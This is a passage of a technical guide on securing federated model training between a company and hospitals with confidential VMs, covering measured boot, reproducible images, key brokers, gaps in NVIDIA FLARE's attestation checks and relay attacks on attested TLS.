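NVIDIA recommends both encryption and dm-verity, but its description of the disk layout lists only encryption for the main file system and does not specify where dm-verity applies. The example boot arguments mount that file system as writable, but a disk protected by dm-verity must be read-only.

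This gap affects the hospitals more than the company. If the company built the disk and kept the key, encryption is good evidence that no hospital has added a program to it. But the company could have put any training program on the disk without changing the measurement, so a hospital can't tell from a matching value which program the disk contains. A root hash in the measured boot files would tie the measurement to the disk's contents for both sides.

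### What FLARE leaves outside the measurement

FLARE also keeps several kinds of data on drives that the measurement does not cover and that hospital staff can open. One drive holds the site's settings, such as its privacy policy. Another holds the scans, or the address of a file server that has them. Staff can also read the logs, which lets them find out why a machine failed to start.

This is sensible because the hospital already has the scans, so hiding them from it would achieve nothing, and each hospital may need its own privacy settings. But the company cannot tell from the measurement which scans or settings a hospital used. The logs are also a risk to the company, because a debugging line that prints the model's weights would reveal them to the hospital. Checkpoints, the copies of the model that the program saves during training, go to an encrypted workspace instead.

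Settings can be as dangerous as code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system for WhatsApp loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider could have used those settings to make the system run other code while the attestation still passed. The auditors found a similar problem with the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware. Meta fixed both problems before launch by restricting what the settings may contain and having the measured boot process check the tables. The auditors advise developers to measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

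In NVIDIA's FLARE example, the first script that the training container runs is on the unencrypted settings drive. The provisioning software signs the files on that drive, and the container starts the script with the `--verify` option, but the guide does not explain what this option checks. If the script checked itself, someone who altered it could also remove the check. The company should make sure that the checking program is on the encrypted disk or in the measured boot files.

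FLARE also bans code that arrives at run time. Somebody who starts a training job can submit only a configuration, which selects from components already in the image, and FLARE checks each component against a list of allowed ones before loading it. This stops the company from adding a new program after the hospitals have finished their review. A configuration can still combine approved components in ways that the reviewers did not consider. An entry on the list can also allow a whole package, in which case the reviewers have to read everything in it.

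### Trusting whoever builds the image

NVIDIA's design assumes that the person who builds the image and the computer they use are fully trustworthy. This suits the company if it builds the image itself. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, part of the related design for running finished models, similarly makes the model's provider responsible for securing the image.

The hospitals are in a weaker position because the disk they receive is encrypted with a key they do not have, so they cannot check that it contains any training code they approved. If a hospital built the image itself, it would know what was on the disk, but it would also have had access to the key, and the company's weights would lose their protection.

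The hospitals could not easily rebuild the image for comparison either. NVIDIA's *CVM Base Image and Binary Building* tells the builder to install Ubuntu by hand, and the build script adds most other software later. The instructions fix the Ubuntu release and the versions of two tools, but the builder downloads whatever compiler versions are current. Two people who followed the instructions a month apart would probably get different disks.

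### Rebuilding the image to check it

A build is reproducible if the same source code, libraries and tools always produce the same bytes. If the aggregator's build is reproducible, a hospital could rebuild the image, compute its measurement and compare it with the published reference value, without trusting the company's builder.

Few TEE projects have measurements that outsiders can reproduce. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments in *They don't care about this*. Only 27 provided both source code and something to compare a rebuild with. The researchers reproduced the measurements of ten deployments, seven from public documentation and three with the developers' help. Most of the sample came from a list of open-source SGX projects, but the problem also appeared on TDX and SEV-SNP. Of the 12 SGX developers they interviewed, 10 said they did not prioritise or even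 consider reproducibility.

Some of the causes are easy to fix, such as a compiler that writes the current time into a program. Secrets are harder, because outsiders cannot reproduce an image that contains one, such as a private key, or an image whose disk is encrypted with the company's key.

Containers are also hard to rebuild identically. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build containers from 2,000 public code repositories. 56 percent produced a working image, and 2.7 percent of those were identical when rebuilt with default settings. Better settings raised this to about 21 percent. Many of the remaining differences came from developers' choices, such as leaving caches and logs in the image or asking for a library without fixing its exact version. NVIDIA's sample Dockerfile has this last weakness because it asks for `python:3.12` and `nvflare~=2.7.0rc`, which can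 both refer to newer releases later.

Two builds can match exactly and still contain malicious code if both use the same compromised tool. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates this with `strip`, a utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs. The researchers hid malicious code in `strip`, which added it to other programs after compilation. Anyone who rebuilt the software with the same copy of `strip` got the same malicious bytes. A hospital that rebuilds an image should therefore get its tools from a different source than the company did.

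### What a hospital can check when the code is secret

A hospital can only rebuild an image if it has the source code, which the company may want to keep secret. The parties should first ask how much needs to be secret. The weights don't have to be in the image, because they can arrive over an encrypted connection after the machine passes attestation. If the weights are the only secret, the company can publish the training code, put it on a read-only dm-verity disk and let every hospital rebuild the image.

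If the training method is a trade secret, a reference value alone is of little use to the hospital. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a match then proves only that "something with this digest is running". The hospital has to trust the company about everything else.

One remedy is to build the program inside a TEE. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a system that does this, made by their company, Confidential.ai. The source code enters a CVM, over an encrypted connection if it is secret. The CVM builds the program and records the hashes of the source, libraries, tools and result, and the hardware signs a hash of this record. Kettle's own image is reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild that instead of the secret program. They can then be confident that a program came from a particular source, but they still do not know what the source does.

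Imamura proposes a second TEE that inspects the source code with automated tools and signs the results. These could include a search for known security mistakes, a review by an AI model or a check of a mathematical proof. The hospital would receive two signed records:

$$\text{build: } (h_S,\, h_C,\, m_B) \qquad\qquad \text{audit: } (h_S,\, h_C,\, \text{results})$$

Here $h_S$ is the hash of the source code, $h_C$ is the hash of the build settings and $m_B$ is the measurement of the finished program. If $h_S$ and $h_C$ are the same in both records, and the running machine reports $m_B$, the hospital knows, without seeing the code, that the program came from source code that produced those audit results.

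The company could run many audits and show the hospital only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the hospital specify beforehand which audits it requires. The build and audit tools must be trustworthy, and the audit misses any library that the machine later loads from outside the image. If the chip maker revokes a platform version because of a security flaw, the records signed on it become invalid and the company must build again. If the build is not reproducible, the new program may have a different measurement, and every site would then have to replace its image. So far the prototype covers only the audit, which consists of a syntax check and the Bandit scanner, run on a Python script inside SGX.

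Another approach is to restrict what secret code can do. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each party's code in its own sandbox inside a CVM. A manifest lists the participants, the connections between their programs and the permitted outputs, and the attestation covers the manifest so that nobody can change it later. In the paper's benchmarks, programs took between almost no extra time and about twice as long to run, depending mainly on how they used memory.

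A hospital could use such a manifest to ensure that its scans reach only the training program and that only the update leaves. However, the update is derived from the scans, so a malicious training program could hide parts of them in it. This also makes an automated audit difficult, because the audit cannot simply forbid the program from sending out anything that depends on the scans.

The hospitals can also appoint an independent reviewer to read the code under a confidentiality agreement. Meta used outside reviewers for its message service. The security company NCC Group (2025) assessed the system's security and privacy, and Trail of Bits found 28 issues in a separate audit, eight of them severe. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. It did not resolve the other eight, which the auditors had rated as low-severity or informational. Comparing hashes would not have revealed several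 of the problems, because they were in parts of the system that the measurement did not cover.

A review applies only to the version the reviewer read. Meta releases a new base image for its service about once a week, mostly to keep up with changes to the Linux kernel. A federation that trains for ten rounds can keep one image throughout, but must then decide whether a new security flaw is serious enough to replace the image and repeat the review.

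### Keeping a public record of approved images

A transparency log makes it harder to give one participant a different program from everyone else. Meta submits the hash of each component to an append-only log run by Cloudflare. WhatsApp on a user's phone connects only to a machine whose software has a valid signature from the log. Meta could still log a malicious image, but it could not use one against a single user without leaving an entry that others can see.

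The entry is useful only if somebody examines the software behind it. Meta has committed to giving eligible researchers the programs, but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Unlike many transparency logs, this one does not use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes similar to dm-verity's that lets outsiders check whether the operator has removed or changed an old entry. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly.

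Four hospitals could use a simpler method. Each could keep a signed list of the images that all five parties have approved, with each image's reference values, and refuse to send updates to any aggregator whose measurement is not on the list. If the company needed to patch the aggregator after round six, the hospitals would review the new image, add it to their lists and compare the lists to check that they had all approved the same one.

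## Checking the evidence before releasing a model or a key

A reference value is useful only if someone compares it with what a machine reports. In the example, the company runs the key broker, and all five machines run FLARE on AMD processors. One of the hospitals is now ready to start its machine.

### From start-up to the first weights

The hospital's staff run the launch script. The processor measures the starting memory, the kernel boots, and InitApp contacts the key broker. The main disk, which holds the training program, is still encrypted.

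FLARE's broker runs on Trustee, an open-source package. NVIDIA's Trustee setup guide, *Attestation*, describes three services: one handles key requests, one verifies evidence, and one stores reference values. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid evidence. According to Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation*, Trustee follows the background-check model, so the hospital's machine sends it raw evidence.

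The broker sends a nonce, and InitApp passes it to AMD's security processor, which returns it inside a signed report. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) explains each field of the report. The table lists the checks that matter most to the company.

| Check | What the verifier looks for | What the hospital could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | A chain from AMD's root key, through an intermediate key, to the key of this chip | Write the report itself on an ordinary computer |
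| Nonce | The number that the broker has just sent | Replay a report from a day when the machine ran the approved image |
| Firmware version | A version that fixes the known flaws | Keep old firmware and use a flaw in it to read the memory |
| Debug setting | Debugging switched off | Copy the weights out of memory with debugging commands |
| Measurement | The reference value for this hospital's image | Start a different kernel that copies the disk once it is open |

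The firmware check relies on how the chip makes its signing key. It combines a secret $s$, unique to that chip, with the firmware version $v$ that it reports:

$$k_v = \mathrm{KDF}(s,\, v)$$

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into a key. Each version gives a different key with its own certificate, so a report signed with an old version's key doesn't match a new version's certificate.

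The report gives both the current firmware version and the "committed" version, which is the oldest one the machine can return to. Suppose version 3 of AMD's firmware fixes a flaw, and the hospital installs it provisionally. The current version is then 3, but the committed version is still 2. If the company checked only the current version, the hospital could pass and then go back to the flawed firmware. Powell therefore treats the current version as informational and recommends checking the committed one.

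The debug setting also needs its own check. The hospital's staff start the virtual machine and choose its settings, so they could turn debugging on without changing the firmware, kernel or boot arguments. NVIDIA's architecture document lists the launch policy, which includes the debug setting, among the inputs to the measurement. Powell, however, shows the policy as a separate field of the report and describes the measurement as covering the guest's memory. If Powell's description is correct, a machine with debugging on would still have the approved measurement.

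NVIDIA's example policy tests only the measurement and relies on Trustee's default attestation policy for everything else. Before the first round, the company should start one test machine with debugging on and another with old firmware. If either receives a key, the company needs to add conditions to the policy.

If every check passes, the broker releases the key and InitApp opens the disk. The training program then starts, registers with the aggregator and receives the weights.

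### A token to read or a key to withhold

In the OpenFL flow that Parvanov and Shah outline, Intel's attestation service compares an enclave's quote with the federation's policies for hardware, firmware and code. If the enclave passes, the service issues it a signed token instead of a key. Anyone can verify the token with Intel's public certificate.

However, this flow lets a federation train even if nobody reads the tokens. A hospital is protected only if it obtains the aggregator's token, verifies the signature and expiry date, confirms that the measurement is the approved one, and refuses to connect if anything is wrong. It also has to repeat the check, because the federation may change its policies. Parvanov and Shah acknowledge that these steps are partly manual and suggest automating them.

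With a key broker, forgetting the check leaves the machine without the key it needs to start work. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar arrangement for licensing a model to a customer. The provider ships the encrypted weights and keeps control of the key-release policy. If the customer runs a different program, or the right program with different arguments, it cannot decrypt the weights.

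The company behind that article sells such a system but acknowledges a difficulty. Each machine runs several containers, and the hardware's measurement covers the machine as a whole. If the broker relied on that measurement alone, any container could collect the keys meant for other containers on the same machine. A hospital that ran several studies in one CVM would have the same problem. FLARE avoids it by building a separate image for each site's workload.

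Hospitals can protect their scans with a key in the same way. Parvanov and Shah propose encrypting the training data and giving the key only to an attested enclave. A hospital in the example could run its own small broker and release the key to its scans only to the training program that its staff approved. If the company shipped a different program, that program could not decrypt the scans. In FLARE, data owners have to add this encryption themselves.

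A broker protects only what its key encrypts, and it cannot take back a key it has released. FLARE's disk key protects the training code and anything else on the disk. The weights reach the hospital later, over the network, so their safety depends on how the aggregator checks its clients.

### Adding the GPU

InitApp doesn't use the GPU, so the first check covers only the processor. The GPU will hold weights and scans during training, and NVIDIA adds a second stage that checks the processor and GPU together before the normal workload starts.

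Like the processor, the GPU signs evidence about itself. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that the verifier compares this evidence with signed "golden" measurements that the manufacturer publishes. These measurements cover the GPU's driver and its built-in firmware, the VBIOS.

Even with a genuine GPU, a tampered driver could undermine the system's security, because the driver runs in the virtual machine and sets up the encrypted session with the GPU. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete solution. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which on Google Cloud machines loads only drivers with a valid signature.

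The verifier must also confirm that the processor and GPU reports describe the same machine. Otherwise, a hospital could combine reports from two different computers. The Confidential Containers project, which develops Trustee, prevents this by having the guest collect the GPU's evidence first and put a hash of it in the processor's report, which the processor then signs.

Intel's service verifies the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and issues one token with both results. A single request can cover up to eight GPUs. Such combined results have no settled format yet. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes one for Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, so that a relying party can confirm the parts belong together before it releases a key.

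### Checking again while training runs

FLARE continues to check machines after they start. Each machine first attests to itself, which catches mistakes such as a GPU that is not in confidential mode. A malicious program could skip this check.

The machines then check each other. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, a client sends the server a token when it registers, and the server verifies the token and replies with its own. In FLARE, a "token" is the hardware's report in a form that the software can send, and no outside service has confirmed it. After registration, every site periodically requests new tokens from all the others. With the example settings, this happens every 120 seconds, so the five machines in the example exchange 20 tokens each time.

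If one site fails the check, the whole system shuts down. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.confidential_computing.cc_manager* (2023), a site also fails if it doesn't answer within a time limit, which is ten seconds by default. This rule helps protect the company's weights, but one hospital with a poor connection could repeatedly stop training for everyone.

The code automatically passes any site that is missing from the list of confidential sites, and clients ask the server which sites to check. It also verifies whichever tokens a site sends without requiring one of each kind, so a hospital whose GPU would fail attestation could send only its processor's token and pass.

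The check of AMD processors is weaker still. NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.confidential_computing.snp_authorizer* (2024) first runs an snpguest command. This command checks that AMD's certificate and the report give the same firmware versions and that the chip's key signed the report, as shown by the output printed in AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*. The code then checks whether the nonce has appeared before. It doesn't compare the measurement with a reference value, check the debug setting, or require a minimum firmware version.

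The machine being checked also supplies the nonce here, whereas in Trustee the verifier supplies it. An administrator could therefore collect reports inside any genuine AMD CVM and present them later from an ordinary computer. Each report would have a valid signature and a nonce the other sites had not seen. NVIDIA's earlier version of the code was weaker because every report contained the same 64 bytes in place of a nonce, so a single saved report would have been enough.

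These gaps could let a hospital bypass the key broker. The files a site uses to join the federation are on its unencrypted settings drive, so an administrator may be able to copy them, connect their own program and present a valid AMD report. That program would not need the disk key, because the aggregator would send it the weights directly.

The company can fix this in its own deployment. The aggregator could supply the nonce itself and compare each client's measurement with the reference value, or it could encrypt the weights with a key that clients get only from the broker.

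Even with these fixes, a repeated check would miss a break-in to the running program, because the measurement would stay the same. Periodic tests therefore reveal less than NVIDIA suggests when it describes them as a way to make sure that a system is not compromised. They can detect that a site has restarted with a different image or that its GPU has left confidential mode.

### Who should run the verifier and the key broker

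Whoever controls the policy can approve a program for everyone who relies on that policy. In FLARE, the project administrator sets up the broker, and changing its policy requires a private key. NVIDIA's guide tells administrators to get this key from the FLARE team, along with the policy file and the script that updates it. A federation should generate its own private key, because anyone with a copy of the FLARE team's key could add a rule that releases the company's keys.

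Control of the reference values can matter as much as control of the policy. A policy can either state a measurement or refer to a stored reference value. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the model's provider writes the key-release policy, but the software supplier and the platform's operator register the reference values. If the policy accepts whatever they register, they can approve a new program without the provider's agreement. A provider that wants to make the final decision about which programs can receive the key should write the measurement into the policy itself.

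The company has the best reason to run the broker for its own weights and code. It has less reason to be strict when checking the aggregator for the hospitals, because it chose the aggregator's program and might benefit from seeing their updates. Each hospital therefore needs its own verifier or one that all the hospitals trust. They all check the same aggregator, so they could share the cost of a single verifier.

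A cloud provider's verifier is convenient, but if the machines are in the same cloud, the provider is vouching for its own service. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Google's Confidential Space could use Intel's service as an independent verifier. For machines with Intel processors, this requires little additional trust, because the parties already depend on Intel's hardware. However, an outage at Intel could stop a hospital's machine from starting. With NVIDIA GPUs, the combined check also depends on NVIDIA's service.

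The parties can also share control. *SECFL* (Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes an early design built on OpenFL and SGX. All the clients agree on a set of policies, and a component called the Security Policy Manager enforces them. A policy identifies each training program by its hash and by the contents of the files it may read. The manager attests every client and the aggregator before it gives them their decryption keys.

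The manager itself runs in an enclave. Clients attest it before they upload their policies, and it generates the keys inside the enclave, where no person can see them. The parties can therefore let a cloud provider host it without giving the provider control over its decisions. The provider can still switch it off, and then no machine that needs a key could start.

Attestation can detect a client that changes the approved code or files, but not one that supplied misleading data from the beginning, so Le Quoc and Fetzer go too far when they say it lets their system detect all malicious clients. Their two-page paper describes a demonstration and includes no tests of attacks on the manager. The idea still suits a federation in which nobody wants the company to approve programs alone, because the five parties could require all five signatures for any change to the policy.

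### Replacing an approved image

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in the Linux kernel on all five machines after round six. The patched images will have new measurements, so the broker will refuse them until someone updates the policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* likewise requires, for finished models, that the operator register a new image's hash before the broker releases production keys to it.

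The order of the steps matters:

1. All five parties review and approve the patched images and their reference values.
2. The company adds the new values to the broker's policy and leaves the old ones in place.
3. Each site restarts with its new image between two rounds.
4. The company removes the old values and deletes the old disk keys.

A hospital that loses power before its update cannot restart if the company has already removed the old image's reference values. But if the company never removes them, a hospital can start the old image, receive the key and use the image's flaw to read the weights. Deleting the old disk keys adds protection in case someone forgets to remove a rule that allows their release. The new disks need new keys, because such a rule could otherwise release a key that still works.

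The second step is riskier than it should be because FLARE's broker cannot change one rule at a time. The administrator has to replace the whole file, and a typing mistake in one hospital's rule could lock that hospital out.

With AMD's processors, a broker can avoid editing its approved measurements at every update. The image's owner can sign a small file, the ID block, that states the expected measurement and the permitted settings. The processor refuses to launch the machine if either doesn't match, and its report includes a hash of the owner's key. The broker could then accept any image signed with that key if its version number was high enough. But whoever held the key could approve a new image alone, so the hospitals should accept this arrangement only if they share control of the key.

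Firmware updates do not change the image's measurement, and the hospitals install them on their own hosts. The company can announce a deadline and then raise the minimum firmware version in its policy. In a rented cloud, the provider decides when to update, and Google warns that updates to AMD's security processor can happen at any time.

Withdrawing approval does not stop a machine that is already running. The machine keeps the disk key in memory until it shuts down, and a signed token stays valid until it expires, even if the policy behind it changes. The company must therefore also make the aggregator refuse clients that still run the old image. FLARE's AMD check cannot do this by itself because it ignores the measurement.

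### What a failed check looks like

A hospital administrator is usually the one who sees a failure, when their machine does not start. The table combines messages from FLARE, Trustee and NVIDIA's design for running finished models. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the expected signals for that design.

| Problem | What the operator sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | "Access denied by policy" from the broker, and a disk that stays locked | Compare the measurement in the boot log with the approved value |
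| Firmware below the minimum | A refusal with a reason code, if the policy checks the version | Update and commit the firmware, then restart |
| GPU driver or firmware without a published reference value | A failed lookup for that version | Install a supported version |
| Expired reference or revocation data | A verification failure that mentions the expiry | Renew the data at the verifier |
| Broker out of reach | A connection error | Check the network and the permitted ports |
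| A FLARE site that does not answer | "Failed to collect tokens from sites", then a shutdown | Find out why that site is silent |

InitApp writes the measurement to the boot log even if the start fails. This helps diagnose mismatches that tampering didn't cause, such as when a machine has more virtual processors than the approved one.

Outdated firmware is easy to overlook. The snpguest output includes lines saying that the firmware version from the certificate "matches the attestation report". This means only that the certificate and the report give the same version, which may be years old, but an administrator could take it to mean that the firmware is up to date.

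In FLARE, an operator is more likely to see a shutdown after a missed reply than an expired token. Although tokens expire after 100 seconds in FLARE's example settings, the code requests a new one for every check, and the AMD verifier never tests a token's age. In OpenFL's scheme, an expired token causes trouble only if the software or person that receives it checks the date.

Some failures are false alarms. Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation on its machines may report a mismatch in measurement number 9 because of a known fault, which it is working with NVIDIA to fix. Restarting from inside the virtual machine doesn't help; the operator has to stop the machine completely and start it again. Someone who has seen this several times may be tempted to add an exception for that measurement to the policy, but the verifier would then miss a real change to it.

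## Making sure the attested machine is the one at the other end

Once a hospital has checked the aggregator's evidence, it knows that an approved machine exists somewhere. Before sending an update, it also needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside that machine.

In an ordinary cloud network, the TLS connection can end at a machine other than the attested one. Cloud services often put a gateway in front of their machines, and some gateways decrypt the TLS traffic before passing it on. If the company used such a gateway, anyone who controlled it could read the hospitals' updates outside any TEE, while the aggregator behind it still passed every check. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, a second layer of encryption that ends only in the protected machine.

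Someone could also deliberately connect the hospital to the wrong machine. In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the approved machine, but the connection ends at a different one. In a diversion attack, the connection ends at a machine that runs the approved program but is in the wrong data centre. A relay is worse for the hospital because the machine that receives its update may have no protection. After a diversion, the approved program still protects the update unless the machine's owner can defeat the hardware's protections.

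### What the evidence has to be tied to

Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation to tie the evidence to the connection. Following the keys through a TLS 1.3 handshake, the exchange that opens a connection, shows why this is difficult.

The hospital and the aggregator each pick a secret number for this connection, $x$ and $y$, and send each other the key shares $g^x$ and $g^y$. Both can then compute $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper cannot. The aggregator sends its certificate, a signature made with the certificate's private key, and a closing message called Finished. Both sides derive several keys along the way, and the hospital encrypts its update with the last of them:

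$$k_{\text{app}} = f\big(g^{xy},\; H(\text{all messages up to the server's Finished})\big)$$

Sardar (2026), in *Binding Properties for draft-fossati-seat-expat*, ranks attested connections by which secret the evidence is tied to. The weakest tie is to the Diffie-Hellman shared secret $g^{xy}$, the next is to the key that protects the client's part of the handshake, and the strongest is to the application key $k_{\text{app}}$. Only the strongest covers the data the hospital wants to protect.

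Designs also differ in when the TEE produces its evidence.

| Timing | How it works | What the evidence is tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | The TEE generates a key pair and puts evidence about it in the certificate, as in Intel's RA-TLS | The certificate's key, which the server can use for many connections |
| During the handshake | The server sends new evidence along with its certificate | Values available by then, such as a nonce from the client or the server's public key |
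| After the handshake | The two sides open an ordinary connection, and the server then sends evidence over it | A value derived from the completed handshake |

Evidence sent during the handshake cannot include the application key, because that key depends on the message carrying the evidence and on later messages.

Exchanging attestation reports after the handshake is not enough by itself to show that the attested machine is the one at the other end. FLARE's machines do this, but nothing in the reports from AMD processors ties them to the connection.

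### What the formal analyses found

In the April 2026 talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar summarises two analyses from TU Dresden, each done with different co-authors. The first found that connections could be diverted to another machine under both RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard for providing attestation evidence during the TLS handshake. Sardar gives two reasons in slides for the software conference FOSDEM (2026). Without a certificate from a recognised authority, nothing authenticates the server's identity, and if the measurement leaves out the server's hostname, the evidence would match a machine in any data centre.

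In the second analysis, reported in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) looked for relays in designs where diversion was already fixed. They used ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break a stated property. They modelled seven ways of tying evidence to the handshake: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early in the handshake, the server's public key, and three combinations of these. None linked the evidence to the application traffic. They conclude that attestation during the handshake "may not" be able to provide this link alone, which leaves open whether a method they did not model could.

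The attack works only if the attacker obtains the short-lived private key that the server's TLS software uses during attestation, according to the vulnerability record reproduced in Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). That key is inside the confidential virtual machine, so something must already have gone wrong there. Sardar and colleagues mention badly generated keys as one possibility. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success, though the team does not claim that this broke any attested connection.

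The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The scoring details in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) specify local access and high attack complexity, so a stranger elsewhere on the internet could not easily exploit it. The flaw still matters to a hospital, because the aggregator's host is the party it wants protection from.

The analysis models only servers that attest to clients. In the running example, the company also needs each hospital's machine to attest to it before the machine receives the weights, which the analysis does not cover.

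### How vendors responded

Cocos AI, whose platform runs joint computations in TEEs, was the first vendor to publish an advisory. Its *TLS and TEEs* recounts the finding and discusses the limits of Cocos AI's own design. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation in July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn by its authors the next day. Privasys, which makes software for enclaves and CVMs, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists a further critical flaw, published in October, in how another Privasys product checks where data comes from.

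Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, its software for confidential containers. In early September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system for WhatsApp vulnerable to relay attacks. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) limited the problem in Contrast to versions before 1.16.0. Sardar notes that Trail of Bits' extensive audit of Meta's system had missed the relay problem.

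Sardar and colleagues' count of 14 published entries against attestation during the handshake overstates the problem with that timing. Three of the entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw. In the highest-rated entry, policies generated by Contrast failed to detect some substituted images. In another, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report whose field for connection data was empty. A programmer could also make either mistake in a system that attests after the handshake.

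### Whether attestation itself failed

The trade press presented the finding as a possible "fundamental flaw" in confidential computing (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). Van Lare replies in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that one way of building a protocol failed, but the hardware and remote attestation still work. Van Lare is vice president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software.

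The reply is right that nobody forged any evidence and that the analyses assume sound hardware. But a hospital relies on the whole system, and its update would still reach the wrong machine. The relay starts with a key that either leaked from a TEE or was generated badly by software inside it, so sound hardware did not keep the key safe.

Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to set up the connection. This resembles a key broker. If the aggregator encrypted the weights with such a secret, the weights would stay protected whichever machine was at the other end of the connection.

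However, the broker has to deliver the secret to the right machine, so it faces the original problem again. An impostor running identical software could attest from any genuine TEE, although Van Lare argues that it could not, so the broker must also check whose machine it is. Unlike a key made for a single connection, a stolen shared secret also remains usable on later connections until someone replaces it.

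Protocol designers still disagree on a narrower question, which is what attestation evidence must contain to tie it to a connection. In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) propose a design for attestation during the handshake. The evidence covers the server's public key and a hash of the first two handshake messages, which contain both key shares. They argue that this combination is unique to each connection and resists relays as well as evidence sent after the handshake does. Sardar and colleagues object that the evidence includes no secret shared by the two ends.

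The two sides differ mainly over the server's private key. Sheffer and colleagues assume that the TEE generates the key and never releases it, and they rely on the platform to guarantee this. They acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation. Their argument is plausible if the key stays inside the TEE. But a hospital cannot tell from outside whether the key has leaked, so it has good reason to prefer a design that would remain secure if the key leaked.

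The IETF's working group on attested connections, SEAT, is considering both approaches. Its charter, on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, allows the group to add extensions to TLS 1.3 but not to change its existing messages or keys. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the standard is being written. By late September 2026, the group had adopted only a paper on use cases, according to the IETF's document list. The drafts for attestation during and after the handshake were still individual proposals, so a federation that deploys attested TLS now has no finished standard to follow.

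### Sending evidence after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to move to attestation after the handshake. Sardar has a stake in this advice as lead author of the main proposal, but four of the five authors of the rival draft also signed it. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, build on an existing TLS feature that lets either side prove something more about itself on an open connection. For a hospital checking the aggregator, it would work like this:

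1. The hospital's machine and the aggregator complete an ordinary handshake, and the hospital's machine checks the company's certificate.
2. The hospital's machine requests an authenticator, a small bundle of messages containing a certificate, a signature and a closing code.
3. The aggregator gets evidence from its TEE that includes a value derived from the completed handshake, and returns it in the bundle. The closing code uses a key from the same handshake, so the bundle fails on any other connection.
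4. The hospital's verifier checks the evidence, and its machine sends the update only if the evidence passes.

The two sides can repeat the last three steps before every round without reconnecting. The disadvantage is that the application has to carry these messages itself instead of leaving everything to the TLS library. *Application-Layer Transport for Exported Authenticators and Attestation* (Reddy and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a way to do this, which a framework such as FLARE would have to add. The proposal's security is also less settled than the flaws it is meant to fix, because its formal analysis was still under way in April 2026.

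### Holding back data until the check passes

After an ordinary TLS handshake, the connection is ready for use, so a carelessly written client could send its update before the attestation evidence arrives. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to prevent this without changing the application or its TLS library.

A program inside the server's CVM watches for key shares that the machine's own connections send. For each new connection, it requests evidence containing a hash of the server's role, the type of key exchange and the key share:

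$$b = H(\text{server},\; \text{group},\; g^y)$$

On the client's side, another program lets the opening message through and holds back everything after it. It computes $b$ from the key share that its own connection received and compares the result with the evidence. If they match and the evidence satisfies the policy, the program releases the waiting data and stops holding data back. Otherwise, it drops the waiting data.

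The delay is small. In tests on Linux, Windows and macOS, a one-kilobyte request took between 2.9 and 5.8 milliseconds longer than over ordinary TLS, and a 64-megabyte transfer took at most 4.6 percent longer. When both ends were CVMs and attested to each other, as the machines in the example would, a small request took 8.9 milliseconds. The server could handle only about 270 new connections a second, because the hardware needs over three milliseconds to produce each report. Five machines would never reach this limit, but a federation of millions of phones might. All the servers used processors from Hygon, a Chinese manufacturer, so the timings may differ on AMD or Intel hardware.

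Gu and colleagues prove that stealing the certificate's private key is not enough to read a client's data, because the evidence covers a key share made for one connection. This guarantee holds only if $y$ and the keys derived from it stay inside the TEE. It also covers only full handshakes, so a federation would have to turn off TLS session resumption.

TLSLatch has a faster mode that sends data immediately and confirms connections in batches, typically within five seconds. A hospital should not use this mode for updates, because it cannot take back an update sent to the wrong machine.

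### Identifying the owner and the program outside the enclave

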